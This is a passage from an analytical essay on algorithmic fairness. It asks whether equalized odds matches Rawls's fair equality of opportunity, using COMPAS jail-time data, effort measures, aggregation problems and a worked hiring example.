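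### Measuring effort literally

The economists' "effort" covers everything a person is accountable for, but some researchers have tried to measure effort in the everyday sense. Two people may have identical CVs even though one had to work much harder for theirs. *Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that decisions should be independent of group among people who have made the same effort E, written Ŷ ⊥ G | E. This is separation with effort in place of the true label.

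Nguyen and colleagues model their measure of effort on the physics formula for force, mass times acceleration. They replace mass with disadvantages outside a person's control, such as growing up poor, and acceleration with the way a record changes over time. Suppose someone earns $60,000, then $90,000, then $100,000. Income rises every year, but its growth slows by $20,000, which would count as negative effort. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use running totals of income, which are $60,000, $150,000 and $250,000. These totals grow by $90,000 and then by $100,000, so the acceleration is $10,000, which is the latest annual rise in income.

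This measure of effort has clear weaknesses. A worker whose factory closes gets a negative effort score, and because the formula multiplies the change by disadvantage, the same loss of income counts more heavily against someone who grew up poor. Nguyen and colleagues applied the measure to a survey of 704 American households and to court records from Maryland. In the court data, effort is measured from changes in the number of arrests that led to charges, so police conduct affects measured effort just as it affects labels. They have better evidence that effort matters to people's sense of fairness. In a preregistered experiment, participants judging fairness gave more weight to how a record had changed over time than to its total.

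Other researchers measure how much a person would have to change to get a better decision. Kaul's *Margins and opportunity* (2018) uses the person's distance from the cut-off. Suppose a lender predicts perfectly with a cut-off of 600, and refused applicants average 580 in group 1 and 520 in group 2. Equalized odds holds, but refused applicants in group 2 are on average four times as far from the cut-off. Kaul measures distance along the line between a group's typical bad and good candidates, to exclude changes that are impossible in practice, such as a change of sex.

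Kaul's criterion, "mobility", is the average distance of accepted people above the cut-off minus the average distance of rejected people below it, and it must be the same for each group. This can hide the difference in the lending example, where the result is 30 points in both groups if accepted applicants average 650 in group 1 and 710 in group 2. On American income data, a simple classifier that Kaul built from group averages came close to equal mobility and three standard classifiers did not, but Kaul's classifier often made substantially more errors.

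In fair equality of chances, past effort might justify a larger benefit, so it could serve as J. The effort a person still needs to make is a burden that the decision rule imposes, so it belongs with the benefits and harms in A.

### COMPAS and days in jail

We can test both assumptions on a real system, COMPAS. Kasy and Abebe re-analysed the Florida data with time in jail as the outcome that matters to defendants, and compared three sets of scores. The first was the actual scores. The second lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. The third represented perfect prediction, giving the highest score to everyone arrested again within two years and the lowest to everyone else. Their estimates of jail time assume that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features, which they call a strong assumption.

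In the table, a positive is a higher-risk score. The error rates for the shifted scores are calculated from the shares that Kasy and Abebe report, and those for the actual scores come from ProPublica.

| | Shifted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, Black / white | 63% / 65% | 72% / 52% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate, Black / white | 34% / 35% | 45% / 23% | 0% / 0% |
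| Average days in jail, Black / white | 49.1 / 36.9 | 53.0 / 29.5 | 65.9 / 42.9 |
| Racial gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Spread of jail time (interquartile range, days) | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

Kasy and Abebe judge fairness by predictive values, which differ most between the races under the shifted scores. On that measure, fairness improves from left to right in the table while inequality grows. Equalized odds gives a different result for the first two columns, because the shifted scores almost meet it. They also halve the racial gap in jail time. The shift works like a separate cut-off for each race, as in Hardt and colleagues' adjustment.

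The last column supports Kasy and Abebe's objection better. Perfect prediction satisfies equalized odds exactly, but the racial gap is almost as large as under the actual scores, and jail times vary far more. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the races rises at this step too, but in their figures the gap shrinks by half a day. Equalized odds can thus hold whether the gap is 12 days or 23. As prediction improves, more of the difference in recorded arrests (52% against 40%) becomes a difference in scores.

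The shifted scores also show that A = Ŷ is far from true. With them, 49% of Black and 47% of white defendants get a higher-risk score, yet Black defendants spend an estimated 12 days longer in jail on average. Different charges and criminal records may explain part of this gap, but it is much too large for the scores to stand in for jail time. D = Y is no more plausible here, because it would use an arrest that has not yet happened to justify a longer stay in jail.

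## Is the result Rawls's principle?

If a decision is worth the same to everyone and the true label measures what people are accountable for, as the proof assumes, then equalized odds is the same condition as the formula that Heidari and colleagues call "Rawlsian equality of opportunity". Whether the formula states Rawls's own principle is a separate question. Economists wrote it to study incomes and schooling, while Rawls wanted principles for a whole society.

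Heidari and colleagues present the result as conditional on its assumptions and write that they do not advocate any particular criterion, so they claim less than the formula's name suggests. Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but object to the word "Rawlsian".

### Before the contest

Rawls's principle is largely about what happens before anyone applies for a position. In the warrior society, only the rich could feed and train their children well, so the 20 gifted children of the rich became good fighters and the 80 gifted children of the poor did not. Let Y = 1 mean that a young person would make a good warrior today. Judges who pick exactly the 20 good fighters make no errors, so they satisfy equalized odds. But a gifted and willing child has a 100% chance of success in a rich family and no chance in a poor one.

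The main objection of Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, is that statistical criteria cover only the moment of decision, while Rawls's principle also covers the education and training that come before it and the course of a whole life. They take this distinction between three places where opportunity can be unequal from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. They therefore reject the claim that equalized odds, demographic parity or equal accuracy expresses Rawls's principle, though they accept the account of Roemer's view.

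A year earlier, Arif Khan and colleagues had themselves listed equalized odds as a version of Rawls's principle in use. They explained that such versions assume that talent and motivation are equally common in every group, so every group should succeed equally often. But that assumption supports demographic parity rather than equalized odds, which leads to equal success rates only if base rates are equal too.

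In the later paper, Arif Khan and colleagues classify equal error rates under a view that Fishkin calls "formal-plus". On this view, a contest should reward only relevant qualifications, but its organizers should correct the test if its errors differ by group. Their example is the SAT, an American college admissions test. Scores overstate how well students will do at college if they can afford a lot of preparation, and understate it if they can't. Fishkin would give the underestimated group bonus points.

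Fishkin's bonus points are a doubtful match for equalized odds. He wants them to make predictions more accurate, whereas equalizing error rates can make predictions less accurate. In the loan example, equalizing the rates raised wrong decisions from 76 to 80. A test that underestimates one group's later performance also violates sufficiency, since people from different groups with the same score go on to perform differently. Correcting this need not equalize the error rates.

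Heidari and colleagues have a partial reply to the complaint about timing. They describe Rawls's view as requiring fair access to qualifications as well as open competition, and their definition does not allow a person's group to affect D. In the warrior society, hunger has affected who would make a good warrior, so the label may not stand for D, and the formula does not justify the judges' choice. But the formula then presupposes the fair start that Rawls wants society to create.

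The last contest also matters in its own right. Suppose that all the children now eat and train equally well, but the judges give 12 of the 20 places to rich children because they know the families. A gifted child then has a 60% chance in a rich family and a 10% chance in a poor one. Rawls would object, and comparing true positive rates would reveal the problem. Checking the contest can therefore be one part of fair opportunity, but it covers only people who enter. In *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that if half of one group decided not to apply, a classifier that satisfied separation before would still satisfy it. If a bank had discouraged those people from applying, most people would call the bank unfair, even though its classifier still satisfied separation.

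### Single decisions and basic institutions

Rawls limited his principles to the basic structure of society. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, uses this limit to argue that some unfairness may be inherent in algorithms. A narrower conclusion is that Rawls's principle does not apply to a single bank's lending rule.

Some followers of Rawls draw the boundary more widely. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the basic structure consists of systems that combine people and technology, and that AI increasingly shapes how they work, so principles of distributive justice apply to AI used in these systems. Samuel Freeman and other Rawlsians think that the principles should also shape private law, including property and contract.

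These arguments are convincing for some algorithms. Courts belong to the basic structure on any account of it, so a risk score used by judges across a country is a reasonable subject for Rawls's principles. The principles also plausibly apply to a credit score that nearly every lender uses, because a person with a low score has almost nowhere else to borrow. The case is much weaker for one firm that screens applicants with its own software, since people it rejects can apply elsewhere.

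An algorithm that belongs to the basic structure is still only one part of it, and Rawls judges the parts by their joint effect on people's prospects. A society could therefore satisfy his principles overall even if a court's risk score had unequal error rates, and it could violate them even if every score satisfied equalized odds.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

The difference principle permits inequality only if it benefits the worst off. A society can violate this principle even if each decision in it satisfies the principle. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, describes this as the lack of an aggregation property. In a small example, two public programmes each choose between an equal and an unequal way of helping two groups.

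| | Group 1 gets | Group 2 gets | Worst-off group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A, equal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Programme A, unequal | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Programme B, equal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Programme B, unequal | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Both equal | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both unequal | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Applied to each programme alone, the difference principle favours equality, because the worst-off group then gets 3 instead of 2. But two equal programmes together give each group 6, while two unequal ones would have given each group 9. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

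This argument counts against the measure that maximizes the average utility of the worst-off group, which Heidari and colleagues propose at the end of their paper and illustrate with crime data. It does not affect their proof about equalized odds, which concerns equal prospects rather than the best result for the worst off.

Equal prospects also have a composition problem, though a milder one. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, note that two distributions can each be fair alone but unfair in aggregate. Suppose that opening a shop takes both a loan and a lease, and that the bank and the landlord each accept 80% of reliable applicants in both groups. In group 1, they consult the same credit file and refuse the same 20%, but in group 2 they use different files and refuse different people, so fewer reliable applicants in group 2 get both the loan and the lease.

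| Of 100 reliable applicants | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Get the loan | 80 | 80 |
| Get the lease | 80 | 80 |
| Get both and can open a shop | 80 | 60 |
| Get neither | 20 | 0 |

The true positive rates match for each decision, but reliable people in group 1 are more likely to open a shop. Group 1 is also the only group in which some reliable people are refused by everybody. The average number of approvals is still 1.6 in both groups, because equal rates for each decision add up to equal averages. The problem arises when one opportunity depends on another, as a job often depends on a degree. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that most algorithms have effects only in combination with others, but set the question aside for simplicity.

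### The willingness to try

The formula assumes that circumstance has not affected effort, whereas Rawls holds that even the willingness to try depends partly on upbringing. However, his principle also compares people who are equally willing. Suppose that 100 equally talented children grow up in rich families and 100 in poor ones. Eighty of the rich children and 40 of the poor ones want to go to university, and in each group half of those who want a place get one.

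| | Rich families | Poor families |
|---|---|---|
| Talented children | 100 | 100 |
| Want to go | 80 | 40 |
| Get in | 40 | 20 |
| Chance for those who want to go | 50% | 50% |
| Chance for all talented children | 40% | 20% |

Read literally, Rawls's principle is satisfied, because children with the same talent and the same willingness have the same chance. The formula is also satisfied if D covers talent and willingness. The objection therefore applies to Rawls nearly as much as to the formula. Rawls doubted that any society could fully equalize the chances of similarly gifted people, and this was one of his reasons for adding the difference principle, which limits what anyone can gain from an advantage of this kind. A lender that adopts equalized odds treats willingness as given, as Rawls's principle does, but without the difference principle to compensate.

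Because "effort" is only a placeholder, Heidari and colleagues could let D stand for talent alone. The comparison would then be 40% against 20%, and the university would fail the test. But applying this stricter version would require knowing the talents of children who never applied.

### What people deserve

D is the benefit a person ought to receive, and Heidari and colleagues conclude that choosing between fairness criteria means choosing between assumptions about what people "morally deserve". Rawls rejects moral desert as the basis for dividing income and wealth. In section 48, he argues that people are entitled to what a just set of rules promises them, and that these entitlements, which he calls legitimate expectations, do not measure moral worth. Similarly, spectators may say that the losing side deserved to win a match because it showed more of the skills the game calls for, without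 meaning that the winners should hand over the cup.

One can restate D in these terms. Suppose a firm announces that it will hire people with an accounting certificate, and some people spend two years earning one. They have a claim to be considered because they relied on the announcement. In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use "desert" for something close to this. They define merit as a person's usefulness to the institution's goals, and they base desert on investments that people had good reason to expect would count. They argue on this ground that an employer should not pass over equally prepared applicants who might leave to start a family, even if passing them over would suit the employer.

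This reply removes the conflict over the word but weakens the result. If the firm had asked for a welding certificate, different people would have had the claim. A legitimate expectation depends on the rules, so by appealing to it we can show that the firm broke its own rule, but not that the rule was good. Rawls would judge the rule by the society it belongs to.

Loi and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, because their justifier J need not be desert. Rawls's objection to moral desert then no longer applies. But the principle is also no longer specifically Rawlsian, since someone who believes that wealth should follow virtue could use it equally well.

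### Trials and fair bets

Rawls calls the kind of fairness found in fair bets pure procedural justice, and fair equality of opportunity helps to secure it. Equalized odds seems to fit his example of the criminal trial instead, where there is a correct result that the procedure may miss. Equalized odds needs a true label, and terms such as "false positive" presuppose that one decision would have been correct.

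Two of the original authors now place their principle there. Fair equality of chances, the later version by Loi and colleagues, does not apply to pure procedures such as elections, whose fairness does not depend on which candidate wins. The later principle therefore has a different role from the one Rawls gave to fair equality of opportunity.

Subtracting D made no difference to the proof, so D need not represent how much anyone ought to get, even though the vocabulary suggests that it does. It only has to sort people into classes so that their prospects can be compared. Rawls's principle sorts people by talent and willingness in the same way, without promising the talented a position. In the warrior society with equal food and training, 100 equally gifted young people compete for 20 places, and each has a 20% chance. If Y = 1 means "gifted and willing", the true positive rates are equal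 at 20%. The 80 who miss out count as false negatives, although nobody made a mistake, because there were only 20 places.

The formula can thus describe a pure procedure if its label marks talent and willingness, but not under Heidari and colleagues' reading, in which a system's errors distribute benefits and harms.

### Loans, bail and diagnosis

Rawls's principle concerns access to offices and positions. Heidari and colleagues extend it to lending, housing and other areas, arguing that the scope of equal opportunity has grown over time and citing Wikipedia for this. Popular usage has widened, but Rawls's reasons do not automatically apply to the new areas. He thought opportunity so important partly because people realize themselves through skilled and responsible work, whereas a correct diagnosis is valuable for other reasons.

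The paper's main example, an employer who sets salaries, fits Rawls's equality of opportunity less well than it seems to. In his 1958 essay "Justice as Fairness", Rawls explained that by inequalities he meant differences in the benefits and burdens attached to positions, such as wealth and prestige. In his later theory, the difference principle governs how large these differences may be, and fair equality of opportunity governs who can reach the positions. An employee's salary therefore falls mainly under the difference principle.

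Bail is even further from the principle. Rawls ranks the basic liberties, which include freedom from arbitrary arrest, above opportunity. A Rawlsian who objected to jailing harmless defendants would object first on grounds of liberty, whether or not courts jailed them at the same rate in each group.

Arif Khan and colleagues limit equal opportunity to cases where someone distributes a social good according to relevant qualifications. They apply it to COMPAS by treating the algorithm as a way of allocating help such as counselling, although they think nobody should use such an algorithm. This description omits that courts also used COMPAS scores in decisions about detention.

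Rawls's principle fits university places and jobs best, and loans are a harder case. A loan is not a position, but it can pay for a degree or start a business, and a person who cannot borrow may never reach the position the loan would have led to. If lenders refuse talented people from poor families more often than equally talented people from rich ones, Rawls has a reason to care. Because he is concerned with what the loan leads to, his principle covers a student loan better than a loan for a holiday.

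### Other readings of Rawls

Other researchers have drawn different rules from Rawls. In 2016, Matthew Joseph and colleagues used the name "Rawlsian fairness" for the rule that an algorithm must never favour a worse applicant over a better one. The rule applies even while the algorithm is still learning who is better, so the algorithm must treat two applicants alike until it has evidence of a difference. Because the rule takes people's present abilities as given, it is closer to careers open to talents than to fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls proposed instead.

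A second family of rules starts from the difference principle. *MinMax fairness* (2024) presents Rawls's theory as the foundation for a solution to algorithmic bias, citing the veil of ignorance and his acceptance of inequalities that serve the worst off. The usual minmax rule picks the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible. Heidari and colleagues also consider giving the worst-off group the best possible result instead of requiring strict equality. They say that this keeps the spirit of equal opportunity, though not the letter, and avoids levelling down.

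Rawls ranks fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, so only a gain in opportunity for those who have the least opportunity can justify unequal chances, not a gain in their income. His text therefore gives some support to a rule that maximizes the opportunities of the worst-placed group, but a rule that maximizes that group's welfare is not a version of his opportunity principle.

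Other proposals draw on the veil of ignorance, Rawls's device for choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. Heidari, Gummadi and Krause wrote one with Claudio Ferrari, *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), which rates a model by how much a cautious person would value it without knowing which of the affected people they would be. The rating is an average that gives extra weight to people who do badly, so a large enough gain for others can outweigh a loss for the worst off, which Rawls's difference principle rules out. The earlier method that did so poorly in the crime-data comparison comes from the same paper. Buijsman's *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) uses Rawls as a basis for choosing among fairness measures when a system cannot satisfy them all.

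### One hiring round

The following example shows how much these readings differ. An employer has 200 jobs and 400 applicants, half from richer families and half from poorer ones. A test sorts the applicants into strong, middle and weak bands. Everyone in the strong band would do the job well, half of the middle band would, and nobody in the weak band would.

| Band | Richer families | Poorer families |
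|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 10 |
| Middle | 100 | 100 |
| Weak | 10 | 90 |

The employer hires all 100 strong applicants and has 100 jobs left for 200 people in the middle band. It can expect 150 good employees however it divides those jobs.

| Rule | Middle-band hires, richer / poorer | All hires, richer / poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Never favour a worse applicant (Joseph and colleagues) | 50 / 50 | 140 / 60 |
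| Equalized odds | 30 / 70 | 120 / 80 |
| Best hiring rate for the worse-placed group | 10 / 90 | 100 / 100 |

Joseph and colleagues' rule requires a lottery that gives everyone in the middle band the same chance, because they are all equally likely to do the job well. Equalized odds forbids that lottery, because under it the employer would hire 82% of the richer applicants who would do the job well (115 of 140) but 58% of the poorer ones (35 of 60). To bring both rates to 75%, the employer must give a middle-band applicant from a poorer family a 70% chance and one from a richer family a 30% chance. The false positive rates are then equal too, at 25%.

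The measure that Heidari and colleagues propose at the end of their paper gives a different result from equalized odds, even with the same A and D. A group's average advantage is its hiring rate minus its base rate, and the base rates here are 70% and 30%. With 200 jobs to fill, the worst-off group's average advantage is highest when both groups' averages are zero, which means hiring 140 and 60 people. The measure therefore gives the same number of hires from each group as Joseph and colleagues' rule.

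Other readings do not settle the matter. The minmax rule ranks the three rows equally, because a middle-band decision is wrong half the time whoever gets the job, and the error rate is 25% for both groups in every row. A person behind the veil would also have a 50% chance of a job under every rule. If a job mattered more to poorer applicants because they had less to live on, a cautious person would want the employer to hire as many of them as possible.

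For cases like this, Arif Khan and colleagues start from Roemer's ranking, which here would mean hiring the top 100 from each group. A luck egalitarian would stop there. Rawls, as they read him, would also give the poorer recruits extra support such as tutoring, so that they have equal prospects in the next contest. However, the ranking identifies equally talented people only if talent is equally common in both groups.

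Rawls would ask why 90 of the richer applicants are strong and only 10 of the poorer ones. Suppose that talent and willingness are equally common in both groups, and that richer families paid for a training course. His principle would then require society to open the course to everyone. If it did, each group would have 90 strong, 100 middle and 10 weak applicants. The employer would hire all 180 strong applicants and 20 from the middle band, taking 100 people from each group, and could expect 190 good employees. Every rule in the table would allow this choice.

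In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan arrange such positions from narrow to broad. On the narrow view of equal opportunity, a decision maker should treat people alike if they are alike now. On the broad view, which they attribute to Rawls, society should be organized so that people of similar ability and ambition can do equally well. On the middle view, decision makers should discount differences that past injustice has caused. A Texas law comes close to this by guaranteeing a place at a state university to students in the top 10% of their high school class, whatever the quality of the school. The narrow view places no burden on anyone, the middle view places it on the decision maker, and the broad view places it on taxpayers.

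They link calibration and Joseph and colleagues' rule to the narrow view, and find a "tenuous but discernible" link between demographic parity and the broad view. By their tests, equalized odds falls between the narrow and middle views. Like the middle view, it changes the decision and can cost the decision maker money, as it did in the credit-score study. Like the narrow view, it accepts people's present qualifications as they are, since it compares those who would do the job well today. In the hiring round, it moves 20 jobs from richer to poorer families but doesn't help the 80 poorer applicants who would have been in the strong band if they had taken the course.
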